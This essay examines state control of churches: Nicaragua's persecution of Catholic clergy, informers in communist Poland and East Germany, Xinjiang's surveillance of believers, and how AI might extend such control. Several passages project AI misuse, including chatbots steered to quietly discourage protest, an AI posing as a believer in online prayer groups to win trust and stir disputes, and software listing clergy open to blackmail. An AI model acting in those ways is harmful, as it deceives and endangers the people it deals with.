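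New media have taken authority from clergy before without replacing them. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, points to cassette sermons in the 1970s and later websites offering fatwas, or religious rulings. Chatbots go further because they compose a personal answer that sounds like a scholar's judgment. Islamic scholars traditionally cite their sources and expect to disagree, while a chatbot tends to give one fluent answer and leave out the disagreement. Even so, Ahmad thinks chatbots may help scholars rather than displace them. Saudi Arabia's "fatwa robots" at the Grand Mosque in Mecca, for example, can connect pilgrims to a human scholar by video.

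Developers and governments could steer how chatbots answer religious questions. According to Ahmad, Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN Chat, a general assistant trained on Arabic and Islamic texts, is meant to align its output with official discourse. The United Arab Emirates' Fatwa Council runs a chatbot that answers common questions from a fixed set of approved texts. Believers in many countries can choose other chatbots built by Shia and Sunni developers, including Ansari Chat, whose code is public. A ruler could narrow that choice by blocking apps or requiring them to be licensed.

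General chatbots also favor some religions over others without being told to. In research from 2021, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, mentioned violence in 66% of its completions about Muslims, compared with 5% to 15% for other groups. The bias in newer models is subtler. For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), Israelsen, Carty and colleagues told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked each model for its thoughts. They tested all 182 possible switches between 14 religious and nonreligious groups. Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 7 for how encouraging it was, and its scores closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 28 replies.

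No model openly urged anyone to convert. On average, the models' replies were more favorable to joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths than to leaving them, and the reverse was true for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Replies from Grok 4.20, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were the most uneven. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions, while most others encouraged them. Israelsen and colleagues, most of whom work at Brigham Young University, a Latter-day Saint institution, do not call these differences bias, because some religions are harder to join or leave. They did not test whether the replies changed anyone's mind, and companies have since released newer models.

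A ruler who wanted a quiet church would not need to change its theology. A chatbot could answer questions about prayer and marriage just as a priest would, and advise caution only when someone asked whether to join a march or whether a bishop's letter was binding. Each person would get this advice in private. Unlike the Filipinos who heard their bishops' letter at Mass in 1986, users would not know what their neighbors had been told, even if every answer were honest. (No one has documented a government steering a chatbot in quite this way, so this is a possibility rather than a finding.)

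### Could job loss refill the churches?

AI might also bring people back to church. Jackson and colleagues' automation paper cites research showing that religiosity rises after wars and natural disasters, and that Christians pray more when they fall ill or run short of money. If AI put many people out of work, they would have more worries and more free time, and they would miss the company and sense of purpose their jobs had given them, both of which a congregation can offer. Distrust of machines might also draw people to church. In a supplementary study, religious people viewed automation less favorably than nonreligious people did, even after controls for their attitudes toward science, so churches could become meeting places for people who resented how AI had affected them.

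The evidence that hardship draws people to church is mixed. In the American metropolitan data, poorer areas were clearly more religious, but unemployment made no significant difference. In East Germany, industry collapsed and unemployment soared after 1990, yet Stolz and colleagues show that people left the churches at a higher rate than at any time under communism, mainly to avoid paying church tax. Baptisms rose only slightly and temporarily. Most younger East Germans had never had a religion, so they had no church to go back to. Polish or Filipino workers who lost their jobs might behave differently.

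Recent American surveys are also inconclusive. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that the Christian share of American adults had fallen for many years but had stayed between 60% and 64% since 2019. Chatbots spread widely during those years without causing an obvious collapse in Christian affiliation. But the leveling off began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and most Americans had not lost work to AI, so the figures provide little evidence about what mass job loss would do.

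The loyalty of the unemployed would depend largely on who looked after them. If the state did not, churches could win their loyalty by feeding and housing them, as the Philippine Church did where the government was weak. A ruler made rich by AI could instead pay them, and could make their children's prospects depend on staying away from church, as East Germany did with the Jugendweihe.

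## Nicaragua since 2018

Daniel Ortega once courted Nicaragua's Catholic Church. His Sandinista party voted for a total ban on abortion in 2006, shortly before the election that returned him to the presidency. He and his wife, Rosario Murillo, are now co-presidents. Since 2018 their government has attacked the Church's finances, leaders and worship at the same time, mostly by decree, arrest and deportation.

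### Mediators and protectors

The protests of April 2018 began with students who blamed the government for a fire in a nature reserve. They spread across the country after the government cut pensions, and more than 300 people died. When police shot at demonstrators, priests and bishops opened their churches as refuges, according to Kathpress' *Zu viele im Exil* (2026). The Christian advocacy group Jubilee Campaign (2024) reports that the Church also gave lifesaving aid to the wounded.

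The government asked the bishops to mediate in a National Dialogue with its opponents. Juan Abelardo Mata, then bishop of Estelí, was one of the mediators. In June the bishops gave Ortega a proposal that included early elections. The talks failed, and in July he called the bishops coup plotters.

That same month, gunmen besieged the Divine Mercy Church in Managua, where students from a nearby campus had taken refuge. They fired on it through the night, and two students died. In the morning the cardinal and the nuncio (the pope's ambassador) got the others out. The Warsaw hunger strikers of 1977 had counted on the police not daring to enter a church, but being in a church did not protect the students in Managua from gunfire.

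The government maintains that the Church supported an attempted coup backed by Washington, according to The Tico Times' *UN Experts Condemn Systematic Persecution of Nicaraguan Christians* (2024). Some clergy did take the protesters' side. Rafael Aragón, a Dominican friar, told Panama's La Prensa in *En Nicaragua, hasta rezar requiere permiso, denuncian dos exiliados* (2026) that his radio station supported the protesters and named a man it accused of killing one of them. But sheltering people from bullets or asking a president for an early election is not a coup.

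Revenge for 2018 also doesn't easily explain why the government was still expelling priests in 2026. Catholic Culture's *Analysts link persecution of Church in Nicaragua to regime's succession strategy* summarizes the argument of two foreign-policy analysts that Murillo is preparing to succeed Ortega, who is 81. They think she lacks his personal following and wants to eliminate rival moral authorities while he is still alive.

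### Money and property

In May 2023 police announced that they were investigating several dioceses for money laundering and had found hundreds of thousands of dollars in bags on church premises. The authorities also froze church bank accounts. A church that cannot use a bank would usually turn to cash, which the police were treating as evidence of a crime.

The government's most common method has been to cancel an organization's legal status and take its property. Vatican News' *Nicaragua revokes legal personality of the Caritas of Matagalpa* (2024) reports that it did this to the Catholic charity Caritas in the diocese of Matagalpa on August 12, 2024. A month earlier, the government had closed the Catholic station Radio María, saying the station had not reported where its income came from.

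More than 420 Christian organizations lost their legal status between 2021 and August 2024, by which time the government had also confiscated at least 22 religious media outlets. These counts, reported by Centroamérica 360, come from Nicaragua Nunca Más, a human rights group in exile. In October 2026, Observador's *ONG alertam sobre perseguição a religiosos na Nicarágua* reported the group's latest count of closed religious organizations as at least 1,341. The article dated all of these closures to 2026, but the figure may include closures from earlier years.

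In 2023 the government seized the Jesuits' Central American University, which it called "a center of terrorism organized by criminal groups", according to the Latin Times. It then dissolved the Jesuit order in Nicaragua and took its property. Religious groups can't use foreign money to get around these measures, because all international cooperation now needs government approval, according to ACN International, a Catholic charity. East Germany's government let in Western church money because it needed the coal, but Nicaragua's government seems willing to do without such money.

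### Bishops in exile

In March 2022 the government expelled the nuncio, Waldemar Sommertag. That August, police forced their way into the residence of Rolando Álvarez, the bishop of Matagalpa, and took him away. In February 2023 the government put 222 political prisoners on a plane to the United States, but Álvarez refused to go. The next day a court sentenced him to 26 years in prison, according to The Tico Times' *Inter-American Court Demands Freedom for Nicaraguan Bishop* (2023).

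In December 2023 police arrested a second bishop, Isidoro Mora of Siuna, after he prayed publicly for Álvarez (Vatican News, *Nicaragua*, 2023). A few weeks later the government sent both men to Rome with 18 priests and seminarians, and said this was the result of frank and serious dialogue.

Carlos Herrera, bishop of Jinotega and president of the bishops' conference, complained in November 2024 that the mayor was disrupting Mass with loudspeakers outside the cathedral. Within days he was in exile in Guatemala, according to Centroamérica 360's *Dictadura de Nicaragua destierra a obispo católico tras denunciar boicot a misas*. Silvio Báez, an auxiliary bishop of Managua, had left Nicaragua in 2019, when Pope Francis asked him to go for his own safety.

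Exile has advantages for a ruler over prison. Poland's government kept Cardinal Wyszyński inside the country, and in 1956 it had to bargain with him. An exiled bishop needs no guards, attracts less of a campaign for his release, and can return only if the government lets him in. (This comparison is an inference.)

The threat of exile also weakens the bishops who remain. In an analysis that appears in Confidencial's *After Welcoming the Exiled Bishops*, the Catholic news site The Pillar cites sources who said these bishops were skipping meetings abroad because they feared the government would not let them back in. In November 2026 Kathpress reported that the Vatican had postponed the Nicaraguan bishops' regular visit to the pope, and that this fear was one of the concerns. Cardinal Leopoldo Brenes of Managua, however, traveled to Rome in June 2026 and returned.

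Estimates of how many clergy and nuns the government has forced out come mainly from its opponents. Martha Patricia Molina, an exiled lawyer, counts more than 300 priests and nuns expelled, driven into exile or barred from returning since 2018. InfoVaticana's *Los obispos de Centroamérica a los sacerdotes expulsados de Nicaragua* (2026) cites her figure and one of at least 260 from Freedom House, an American democracy organization. Nicaragua Nunca Más counts at least 261, according to Lucas (2026), in *Bispo é detido após denunciar perseguição à Igreja na Nicarágua*. These numbers agree fairly well, but they may draw on the same reports. Molina's tally up to December 2024, broken down by Periódico Avenida, was 266:

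- 96 people expelled
- 71 who went into exile
- 51 banished
- 48 refused entry

The government is also preventing the Church from replacing the priests it has lost. In 2026 it banned ordinations in four dioceses whose bishops are in exile. Molina told OSV News that more than half the priests of Estelí and Matagalpa have left or been unable to return, and that many of the others are elderly. If the ban holds, the number of priests will keep falling as the older ones die, even if the government forces no one else out.

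On November 11, 2026, the Archdiocese of Managua announced that Bishop Jorge Solórzano had replaced Herrera as president of the bishops' conference (ABC Color, *Episcopado de Nicaragua elige a obispo Jorge Solórzano como nuevo presidente*, 2026). Four of the conference's nine members are in exile, and nobody consulted them, according to Heredia's *Cristofascismo en Nicaragua* (2026). Aragón, who is now in exile himself, accuses Murillo of trying to control the Church by pressuring the bishops at home and sidelining those abroad. There is no public proof that she arranged the change. The remaining bishops may have wanted a president who could attend their meetings, but having one in Nicaragua also means that the police can arrest him.

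The government has also challenged the pope's right to choose bishops. In a 2025 statement quoted by Confidencial, it argued that nothing authorizes the Vatican to "make any kind of appointments" in Nicaragua. The Pillar expects the government to demand a veto over new bishops in return for easing its pressure on the Church.

### Processions and sermons

By Molina's count, the authorities have banned more than 28,000 religious processions since 2019, or roughly ten a day. A priest told reporters that his region's police chief handles the bans and sometimes says he will consult someone. Parishes can still hold processions on church property, but only a procession through the streets shows Catholics and everyone else how many Catholics there are.

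Police also require some clergy to report to a station every week, describe their planned activities and get permission to leave their municipality. Informers record sermons and prayers for the police, according to sources cited in *Bishop and Roman Catholic leaders arbitrarily detained* (2026) by CSW, a religious freedom group. CSW believes an informer's report led to Bishop Mata's arrest.

Mata, by then 80, had retired and largely withdrawn from public life. On Sunday, June 28, 2026, he said Mass in Estelí and prayed for persecuted clergy, naming Álvarez and a priest under house arrest. At 1:30 p.m. the next day, police detained him at a clinic and sent him to El Chipote, a maximum-security prison in Managua. CSW reports that they released him that evening, detained him again the following morning and held him until 4 p.m. They also held two priests and a deacon for 12 hours.

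What happened to Mata next is disputed. On July 4 the Interior Ministry announced that he was at home after an investigation into his properties and family ties, which it called incompatible with his clerical status. Confidencial's *Nicaraguan Bishop Abelardo Mata Released After Alleged Investigation Into His Properties* (2026) notes that the ministry disclosed no findings. Molina replied that he was not at home, citing priests who knew about the case.

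In August, pro-government media broadcast an interview in which Mata said he was well and enjoyed "silence, study, and prayer". Exiles told Sánchez Silva that the interview was staged and did not show the police posted at the property (*Nicaraguan government releases video of bishop who has been missing*). In November, Molina said Mata still could not move freely.

The government has also punished lay Catholics. Gabriel Putoy, a mathematics teacher who took part in processions, spent a year in prison after the 2018 protests because he would not record a video attacking priests. He told La Prensa that in 2023 the government took away his citizenship and his house, erased him from the civil registry and canceled his teaching diplomas.

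### Evangelical allies

Some Protestants have sided with the government. By early September 2026 evangelical leaders had gone to the National Assembly to endorse a constitutional reform, according to La Nación's *¿Por qué los líderes evangélicos de Nicaragua* (2026). El Mostrador's *Exiliados piden a la ONU frenar plan de Ortega* (2026) reports that the president of parliament promised elections would continue, but without anyone considered a traitor to the homeland. The evangelical leaders may agree with the government, fear it or hope to gain an advantage over their Catholic rivals, and it is hard to tell which from a public endorsement.

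Their support has not made Protestants safe. The government spared evangelical churches at first but now targets them as well, according to ECLJ's *The Persecution of Christians in Nicaragua*. Of the 12 religious leaders whose detentions CSW documented in June 2026, six were Protestant, and even some churches aligned with the government reported harassment and threats. Auriol and Platteau's model has the ruler paying clerics for their support. A ruler who can close any church by decree may be able to get support more cheaply, by leaving friendly churches open. (This is an inference.)

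### What the Church still has

The government cannot remove a bishop from office by expelling him. When Pope Leo received Herrera in August 2025, the Vatican still called him bishop of Jinotega (Catholic News Agency, *Pope Leo XIV receives exiled president of Nicaraguan bishops' conference*). The pope met two other exiled bishops that day and Álvarez in November. Unlike China, Nicaragua has not set up a rival Catholic organization with its own bishops.

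Rome's recognition keeps the government from controlling the dioceses but does not enable anyone to run them. The Pillar's sources said that several exiled bishops governed their dioceses from abroad but had to stop because priests who texted or talked with them eventually ended up in exile too.

The Vatican says little, because its criticism has usually led to more arrests. At the United Nations in September 2026, Cardinal Parolin expressed "particular concern" and asked for respectful dialogue. Báez, who now works in Florida, is blunter. In August 2026 he criticized "worn-out dictatorships" that invoke Jesus to entrench their power (ABC Color's *Obispo nicaragüense critica a dictaduras que invocan a Jesús para entronizarse* (2026)).

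The government watches exiles, refuses to renew their passports and intimidates their relatives, according to UN experts cited in JURIST's *UN human rights experts warn of escalation in Nicaragua repression* (2025).

Inside Nicaragua, priests still say Mass and families can pray at home. The foreign press reported Mata's arrest within a day, so people in the Church were still passing on news despite what The Pillar describes as a near-total blackout. But an opposition can no longer expect the Church to lend it a hall, run a radio station or bring out a crowd.

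### What AI would add

Most of this took only decrees, police officers and planes, so Nicaragua gives a rough idea of what a ruler can do to a church without advanced AI. What AI would add is an inference:

| Measure | What it takes now | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Canceling legal status and taking property | A ministry's decree | Almost nothing |
| Expelling a bishop | A few officers and a plane | Almost nothing |
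| Stopping processions | A police chief's order and officers to enforce it | Fewer officers, if robots can do the policing |
| Monitoring sermons | An informer in each church | Automatic transcription and searches |
| Finding out who talks to exiles | Informers and phone searches | Analysis of every message the state can intercept |

Using AI to monitor sermons would save a government little labor. In a hypothetical country with 400 parishes, each with three 15-minute sermons a weekend, eight full-time employees could listen to all 300 hours of recordings in a week.

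If 50 active members of each parish sent 40 private messages a day, the police would have 800,000 to read. At five seconds each, this would take about 140 people working eight hours a day, every day of the week. Covering a million churchgoers would take about 7,000 people. With AI, a small staff could do this work, which would extend surveillance from what priests say in public to what ordinary members tell one another. AI could also identify people who watch an exiled bishop's sermons online, if the state could see their internet traffic.

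Nicaragua's surveillance currently relies on many people. In September 2026 the civic group Hagamos Democracia asked 400 Nicaraguans whether they noticed surveillance or control around them, and 302 said yes. Of those, 61% blamed the ruling party's neighborhood councils or other party bodies, 49% neighbors or informers, and 39% the police. Gutiérrez (2026), in *Tres de cada cuatro nicaragüenses consultados dicen sentirse vigilados*, cautions that the sample was not representative and that the answers reflect only perceptions. The state has also sworn in thousands of volunteer police, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Nicaragua 2025*.

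The government depends on the loyalty of the neighbors who inform for it and the police who enforce its bans. Murillo is unpopular with many government insiders, according to The Pillar, and Vatican officials hope that Ortega's death might create a brief opening for dialogue. If the ruling party split, some neighbors might stop informing and some police might stop enforcing bans until they saw who was winning. An automated system for surveillance and enforcement would keep working for whoever controlled it, so the Church might not get that opening.

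## Informers inside the church and automated surveillance

The secret police of communist Poland and East Germany could open letters, tap telephones and hide microphones, but much of what they knew about churches came from people inside them. Some of these people also tried to change what the church did.

### How a priest became an informer

From 1963 the Polish secret police kept a file on every priest, which they opened when he entered a seminary. Department IV of the interior ministry handled the Church, and the officers who murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko belonged to it.

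A file helped officers work out what a priest wanted or feared. At times, anyone who wanted a passport to study abroad had to sign a promise to report on the trip. The magazine America reported in 2007 that one priest informed on others to get building materials for a new church. Real Instituto Elcano's *The ‘Decommunisation’ Process and the Crisis of the Church in Poland* lists money, career and sex scandals as other possible motives.

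Signing could mean very little. According to the magazine America, most people who signed to get a passport reported only where they had been and what the place was like. After the Catholic journalist Krzysztof Kozłowski talked to the secret police, he immediately told his editor what they had asked. But Stanisław Wielgus, who resigned as archbishop of Warsaw in January 2007, had met officers more than 50 times, according to the documents in his file. He said he had never hurt anyone.

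The Stasi tried imprisoning pastors in the 1950s, then turned to recruiting them. Elisabeth Braw, who wrote *God's Spies*, interviewed Joachim Wiegand, who ran the Stasi's church department, XX/4, in the 1980s. In History News Network's *The Stasi's Cold War Espionage Campaign Inside the Church*, she describes how his officers learned the churches' vocabulary and looked for pastors who felt overlooked or wanted to travel. The officers researched each candidate thoroughly, with help from existing informers, before approaching him. Pastors who agreed reported on colleagues, parishioners and foreign visitors, and even on theology students' beards, which the Stasi took as a sign of rebelliousness.

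The most valuable agents worked near the top of the church hierarchy. Gerhard Lotz, a senior lawyer in the Thuringian church, cooperated with the Stasi from 1955, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. In Magdeburg, the Stasi placed one of its own officers, Detlef Hammer, in the church's head office in 1974, and he became a senior official there. In *Stasi-Überwachung der Evangelischen Kirche der Kirchenprovinz Sachsen*, a report to that church's synod, Schultze (1996) found that Hammer and a second planted official gave the Stasi detailed accounts of what church leaders discussed. No comparable reports had turned up from the years before Hammer took part in the leaders' meetings.

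### How many clergy informed

In Poland, the secret police's own statistics suggest that they listed 10 to 15% of priests as agents at some point in forty years, according to America magazine. Real Instituto Elcano reports that historians who have studied the files estimate that about 10% of the clergy collaborated in some way. Both figures are uncertain. Officers had quotas to meet and sometimes registered people who had never agreed to anything, while some real informers may never be identified because the interior minister ordered Department IV to destroy its files in 1989.

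The church in Magdeburg screened its clergy, other staff and synod members after reunification. By November 1995 it had results for 2,078 people. The Stasi had registered 56 of them as informers, but the church cleared 39, which left 17, or just under 1%. Ten pastors had incriminating contacts. Schultze expected the share to rise, because difficult cases took longer and the screening left out people who had quit before 1993, including Hammer. He reports broadly similar results from other regional churches. The share of informers is a poor measure of the damage, because one man in Hammer's position could tell the Stasi more than dozens of village pastors could.

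A much larger number appears in reviews of Braw's book. Mallinson (2026), in *The Stasi didn't need penal camps to stifle Christianity*, writes that the church department had around 180,000 informers at any one time. This is almost certainly the figure for the entire Stasi. BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), a report by the agency that kept the Stasi's files, counts 189,000 informers for all purposes at the end of 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same total for 1989 and an earlier estimate of 174,000.

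The church department was part of Main Department XX, which also watched government offices, culture and the political underground. The main department ran just over 1,500 informers from Berlin in autumn 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, and district and county offices ran others. In the county of Luckenwalde, a pastor with a public following had 10 to 15 informers reporting on him, though some of them also reported on other clergy. Even with 15 informers for each of the 4,161 Protestant clergy active in East Germany in 1988, and none shared, the total would have been about 62,000.

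The national total is also flawed because it counts files, not people. BStU examined 502 usable files on safe houses and found no civilian helper behind the entry in 49% of them. Many other informers' files had lain untouched for years.

### Poland's patriot priests

These counts are weak evidence of whether infiltration changed what churches could do. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches (2019), in *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration*, tried to measure that effect for an earlier campaign in Poland.

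In September 1949 the communists created a section for priests inside a veterans' association, whose members became known as patriot priests. The government hoped to recruit about 1,000, roughly a tenth of the clergy. The security ministry looked for priests who were quarreling with their bishops, and for survivors of Nazi camps, who it thought would feel grateful to the communists. In its magazines, the group told priests to preach about the six-year plan, collective farming and the fight against the Colorado beetle. The pope excommunicated the editors of one magazine and then those of its successor, but not those of the third.

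Nalepa and Pop-Eleches used historians' work on Radio Free Europe reports to calculate the share of patriot priests in each of Poland's 49 provinces. They also built a database of bishops and church administrators to see which dioceses the government's allies had run. They compared these data with seven opinion surveys from 1985 to 1989. A state polling center had carried out the surveys because the rise of Solidarity had surprised the government, which no longer wanted to rely only on police reports.

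They expected infiltration to work best where the Church was weakest, and combined three measures of weakness into an index:

- whether the area lacked a proper bishop after the war
- how many of its people had recently moved there
- how few years it had belonged to an independent Polish state between 1795 and 1939

All three pointed to the lands Poland took from Germany in 1945, where the Vatican had refused to appoint permanent Polish bishops. Most parishioners were new settlers who barely knew one another or their priest, so it was hard to tell who might be an informer. The pope's control over appointments later protected the Polish Church, but here it left vacancies that the government could fill.

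The index predicted infiltration well. Provinces near the top of the index (the 90th percentile) had an expected share of patriot priests about two standard deviations higher than provinces near the bottom (the 10th). Infiltration of the leadership also rose with the index. Industrial development made no clear difference, and it mattered little which empire had ruled the area in the nineteenth century.

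Infiltration had no measurable effect on how often people went to church in the 1980s, and hardly changed the link between churchgoing and trust in the Church. But it did affect churchgoers' politics. Regular churchgoers generally liked the party less and the opposition more than people who stayed away, but this effect of churchgoing was about a third of a standard deviation weaker in provinces with many patriot priests. The difference was smaller for views of leaders allied with the government, and fell just short of statistical significance.

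The effect came mainly from people born before 1950, who were old enough to have attended church during the campaign. Among younger people it was small and uncertain. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches conclude that a few years of infiltration affected one generation for three decades. The published version, *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (2022), reaches the same main conclusion, that secret agents reduced the Church's influence on the politics of frequent churchgoers.

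These results call for caution, partly because the patriot priests were not very secret. They had an organization and magazines, although individual parishioners may not have known about their own priest. Settlers on former German land also had their own reason to value the communist government, which guaranteed the new border, and this could have weakened anticommunist sermons from any priest. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches included the weakness index in their analysis of attitudes and found that it mattered less than the priests did, but the two are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. The study also does not cover the informers of the 1970s and 1980s, who mostly listened and did not preach.

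If the result is right, though, a ruler can leave a church full, trusted and less troublesome. It also suggests that a congregation whose members have known one another for years is harder to infiltrate than one made up of strangers. An online congregation may be closer to the second kind. (This is an inference.)

### Why the Stasi failed anyway

By June 1989 the Stasi had counted East Germany's opposition groups and identified their leaders, yet in October it could not stop 70,000 people from marching in Leipzig. One explanation is that it had collected more than it could analyze. The files do contain a lot of waste. *Zur Aufarbeitung des Stasiproblems in den Kirchen* (Neubert 1992) describes a human rights group with a subgroup made up entirely of informers. None of them knew about the others, so they carried out their program and then denounced one another to their case officer. Schultze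 reports that as late as 1988 the Stasi considered its information from the churches inadequate.

Better analysis would have spared the Stasi such embarrassments, but it probably would not have saved the government. The Stasi already knew whom to arrest, but according to the Stasi-Mediathek, it could not break up the groups and jail the activists without Erich Honecker's permission, because the decision was political, and Honecker hesitated for fear of losing standing in the West. Wiegand's reports also went to leaders who could do little with them. Braw says in Religion News Service's *When pastors were spies* that people wanted changes far more radical than the government could make. In Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the historian Walter Süß argues that the Stasi could not keep the country stable for long while the economy was failing, and that many of its officers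 knew this.

The Stasi could not have learned from its files how many ordinary people would join a protest once it seemed safe. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that people under communism hid their real opinions, so the revolutions surprised even those who took part. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had shown in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to join can change the outcome. In his example, one person in a group of 100 will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up protesting. But if the person who was waiting for one protester waits for two instead, only the first person protests. So a secret police force could know everyone's opinions almost perfectly and still predict the wrong result.

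Unwillingness to shoot explains more, since nobody in Berlin would give the forces in Leipzig a clear order. Süß points out that in autumn 1989 even Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, favored solutions he had condemned as capitulation when Polish leaders considered them in 1981. Much of this hesitation was probably due to the lack of Soviet backing.

An order to shoot protesters may not be enough to keep an autocrat in power, as Romania showed in 1989. That December, parishioners in Timișoara gathered to protect László Tőkés, a Reformed pastor whom the authorities wanted to evict. The protest spread and soldiers fired on the crowds, but within about a week the army had changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu had fled. In Beijing in June of the same year, soldiers had obeyed the order to shoot, and the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power.

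Braw thinks the church-led protests in East Germany would probably have grown much earlier without infiltration. Neubert, a Protestant theologian who was active in the opposition, argues that the Stasi could disrupt the churches' work but never steer them, because parishes, synods and church groups made their own decisions and argued about them openly. When a bishop or committee went too far in pleasing the state, others in the church objected. Braw's claim is hard to test, but it is compatible with Neubert's, because an agent who can't control a synod may still delay a protest or set two activists against each other.

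AI would remove the shortage of analysts, the least important of these explanations. It might also reduce the uncertainty that Kuran describes, because a system that read private messages would pick up opinions that people hid in public. It could not measure thresholds directly, since many people don't know their own. But a ruler might not need exact predictions if the system could identify the few people most likely to act first and the ruler was willing to arrest them. Surveillance alone would not give a ruler that willingness, loyal soldiers or a foreign protector.

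### The falling cost of listening

A person needs perhaps four hours to transcribe an hour of recorded speech. In an invented example, the secret police bug 200 church offices and rectories and record three hours of conversation in each every day. Transcribing those 600 hours would take 300 typists working eight hours a day. At OpenAI's 2023 price of 0.6 cents a minute, automatic transcription would cost $216 a day. Another program could then search the text for names, quarrels and plans.

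The Stasi concentrated on pastors with a following and the activists around them, and paid much less attention to the ordinary churchgoers who filled the streets in October 1989. An automated system could keep monitoring people like them even if they did nothing of interest for years.

AI could also help recruit informers. Wiegand's officers spent a long time finding out which pastors were bitter or wanted to travel. A program with access to bank records, messages and medical files could, in an afternoon, list clergy with debts, affairs or sick children. The ruler would still need someone to approach them, and they could still refuse.

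The most important difference may be that a camera or microphone does not require an informer's consent. Every informer had to agree to cooperate, even if under terrible pressure, and many people refused. Schultze mentions a synod member whom the Stasi tried to blackmail by making permission for an urgent family trip depend on his cooperation. He gave up the trip.

Machines would be less use for the other things informers did. America notes that for the Polish police, knowing what the Church was doing was the easy part, because they could bug offices and read mail. They also wanted informers to frighten people and divide them. A microphone can't vote in a synod or talk a bishop out of a letter. An AI system could, however, pose as a believer in an online prayer group, win people's confidence over several months and encourage a dispute, and one officer could run hundreds of these false members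 at once. (This is a projection, not a documented case.)

### China

China has gone furthest in applying digital surveillance to religion. In April 2018 officials asked Zion Church, a large unregistered Protestant congregation in Beijing, to install 24 cameras on its premises. The church refused, and that September the government shut it down. Zion then moved much of its worship online and spread to dozens of cities. In October 2025 police detained its founder, Jin Mingri, and about 30 other pastors and members. Jin was accused of illegally using information networks.

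China's rules for online worship took effect in March 2022. An organization needs a license to publish religious content online, and foreign organizations cannot get one. Clergy may preach only on the platforms of licensed religious bodies, to users who have registered under their real names, and nobody may stream or record services such as Masses and baptisms. In 2023 the Christian group ChinaAid reported that believers in parts of Henan province had to register their identity number and occupation on an app called Smart Religion before they could attend a service.

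Surveillance is much more intense in Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghur Muslims live. Police have checked worshipers' identity cards at mosque entrances and put cameras inside. They also use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits and sends officers to investigate people it flags. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app and reported in 2019 that it told officers to look for 36 types of people, including unofficial imams and people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The app also treated unusually high electricity use and dozens of common internet tools, such as WhatsApp, as suspicious.

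According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

In 2023 Human Rights Watch analyzed records of police phone searches in Ürümqi, the regional capital. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police searched 1.2 million phones for files on a list of banned material and found matches on about 1,400. More than half of the matching files were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran, and about 9% were violent.

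The software in Xinjiang directed police and officials rather than replacing them. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs that the region's government advertised in the year from summer 2016, and officials also moved into Uyghur homes for days at a time. Much of what the software did in those years seems to have been simple matching against lists and rules, not the kind of reading that a modern language model can do.

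There is evidence from elsewhere in China that AI prevents unrest. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after protests, and that protests were then less likely under conditions that would otherwise have favored them. They did not study religious groups.

It is much less clear how far Chinese police use newer AI on believers. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance proposals. One proposal was for a tool to search social media for political, ethnic and religious content, and another was for a system to warn of travel by "Uyghur-related" people. The users wanted plans and sales material, and OpenAI did not report that either system was in operation. A program that reads every believer's messages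 and predicts who will organize the next protest is still a projection.

### Errors and countermeasures

A system that looks for a few organizers among many churchgoers will mostly flag the wrong people, even if it is quite accurate. Suppose 1,000 of a million churchgoers organize protests. A system that catches 95% of the organizers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 950 correct names and 9,990 wrong ones. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would still leave 999 wrong names, about as many as the correct ones. A second check by a better model could help, but only if the ruler cares about avoiding mistakes, and Xinjiang's authorities interned people by the thousand on very weak evidence.

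Surveillance also identifies the wrong people because those who know they are being watched change what they say. A churchgoer who has stopped writing about politics looks the same in the data as one who never cared about it.

Talking in person is the oldest protection against surveillance. Catholic priests may never reveal what they hear in confession, and the magazine *America* found no public case by 2007 in which a Polish priest had reported on confessions. A confessional protects against automated surveillance only if nobody has hidden a microphone in it and both people have left their phones at home. Meeting outdoors without phones works for a few friends, but organizing thousands of people this way is slow. Automated surveillance could also detect the pattern if twelve phones from one parish went silent every Thursday evening.

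Encrypted messaging apps stop a government from reading messages as they travel between phones. They do much less to hide who talks to whom, and they offer no protection if the police unlock the phone. In Xinjiang, just having such an app was a reason for suspicion. Encryption protects people best where so many others use the same app for ordinary purposes that the police can't treat every user as a suspect.

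The East German churches' best defense against recruitment was openness. Zwie-Gespräch (1992), a journal about the Stasi's legacy, reports that the churches advised anyone the Stasi approached to say that they had told their pastor or would. The Stasi then left them alone, because a known informer was useless. A church training college in Naumburg made new students promise to tell the rector about any approach. Openness would still work against a ruler who used AI to choose whom to blackmail, provided that priests trusted their superiors to stand by them once the secret was out, but it would not protect anyone from the microphones.

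## If rulers need fewer soldiers and workers

A bishop has no army and cannot shut down a factory, so a church usually puts pressure on a ruler through people whose cooperation the ruler needs. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, workers can strike, officials can quit, and foreign governments can withhold money or weapons. If machines replaced the soldiers and workers, a church could keep its autonomy despite surveillance but be unable to make a ruler change course.

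### Whose cooperation a ruler needs

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him by obeying. In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this into a theory of protest, arguing that subjects supply a ruler's labor, skills and police, and can stop supplying them.

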